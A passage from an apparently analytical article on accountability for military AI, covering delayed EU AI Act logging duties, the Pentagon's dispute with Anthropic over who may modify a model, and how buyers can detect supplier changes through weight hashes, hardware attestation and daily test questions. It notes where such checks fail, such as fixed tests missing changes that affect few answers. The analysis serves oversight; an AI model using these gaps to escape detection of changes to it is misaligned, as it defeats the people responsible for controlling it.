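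The logging duties are also not yet in effect. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. From the new dates, providers will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone has died.

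Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require hashes, signatures or witnesses, so a company could comply with a log that its administrator can rewrite. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a serious investigation. The Pentagon's findings on Minab were still unpublished almost seven months after the strike.

### Who may change a model?

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about the supplier's power over its own product. According to Arms Control Today, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by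 two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A California court had already ruled in August that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

A military buyer needs to know whether a supplier has changed a model, whoever is right about the designation. The June memorandum says that no company may have the capability to disable or "materially modify" a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It calls for agencies to ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can only forbid a company to use such a capability, so removing it depends on the technical arrangement.

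If the supplier hands over the model's weights and the military runs them on its own computers, the military can record the weights file's hash on the day of approval and recompute it before each use. The supplier then can't change the model remotely unless the surrounding software gives it access.

If the supplier runs the model and the buyer only sends questions and receives answers, the buyer can verify much less. The supplier can state a version number or a hash, but the buyer cannot tell whether the model it identifies produced the answers. Attestation from the supplier's hardware could help if the signed evidence covers the weights, the standing instructions and any filters on the answers. The buyer could also repeat a fixed set of test questions every day. As with the sampled satellite images, this would probably reveal a broad change in behaviour but miss one that affects few answers.

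The memorandum doesn't define "materially", and neither arrangement settles what it means. Comparing hashes reveals any change but doesn't show whether it is material. The buyer could require approval for every change, but this would delay urgent repairs. A faster procedure might let the supplier install a security repair immediately on a test copy. The working system would then switch to the repaired version once a named official had signed the new hash.

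The memorandum also contains little about changes made within the government. An officer who changes the model's instructions or lowers its alert threshold could affect its output as much as the supplier could. The approval log should therefore cover changes by both the supplier and the government, and record who approved each one.

### Cost, speed and secrecy

Hashes and signatures cost little to compute, so most of the expense is in checking what goes into the record. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each of 100,000 training images, one pass would take 278 hours, or about seven working weeks. That would be a burden for a small contractor, so Section 1513 is right to require rules that fit the task. The Pentagon could ask for a review of every image used to train a missile classifier, but only a sample of those used to train a program that sorts maintenance photographs.

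A stronger objection is that keeping records takes time, and the memorandum calls for the military to get the newest commercial models "without delay". But a tester who receives a new model with no history has to test everything again. If the record shows that only the image-scaling program changed, the tester can concentrate on that. Records can therefore speed up later updates even though they slow the first delivery. They help less when a supplier retrains the whole model, because a small change in training data can alter its behaviour in unexpected places.

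Secrecy is justified for the contents of many logs, but much less so for the rules that govern them. An adversary would gain little from learning that every target record must include its source and a verification date, or that an inspector general's office countersigns the log. Yet the Pentagon has not released its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, even though it is unclassified. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Outsiders can't check whether it also requires a record of those actions.

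Outside bodies can scrutinise secretive projects without publishing the details. GAO surveyed such projects and still published useful findings, and members of the armed services committees can read classified reports. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House committee from January 2027, said after the November elections that oversight of the Pentagon would be his party's top priority on the committee, with more public testimony from senior officials. The committee could start by asking for the report that was due on 31 August.
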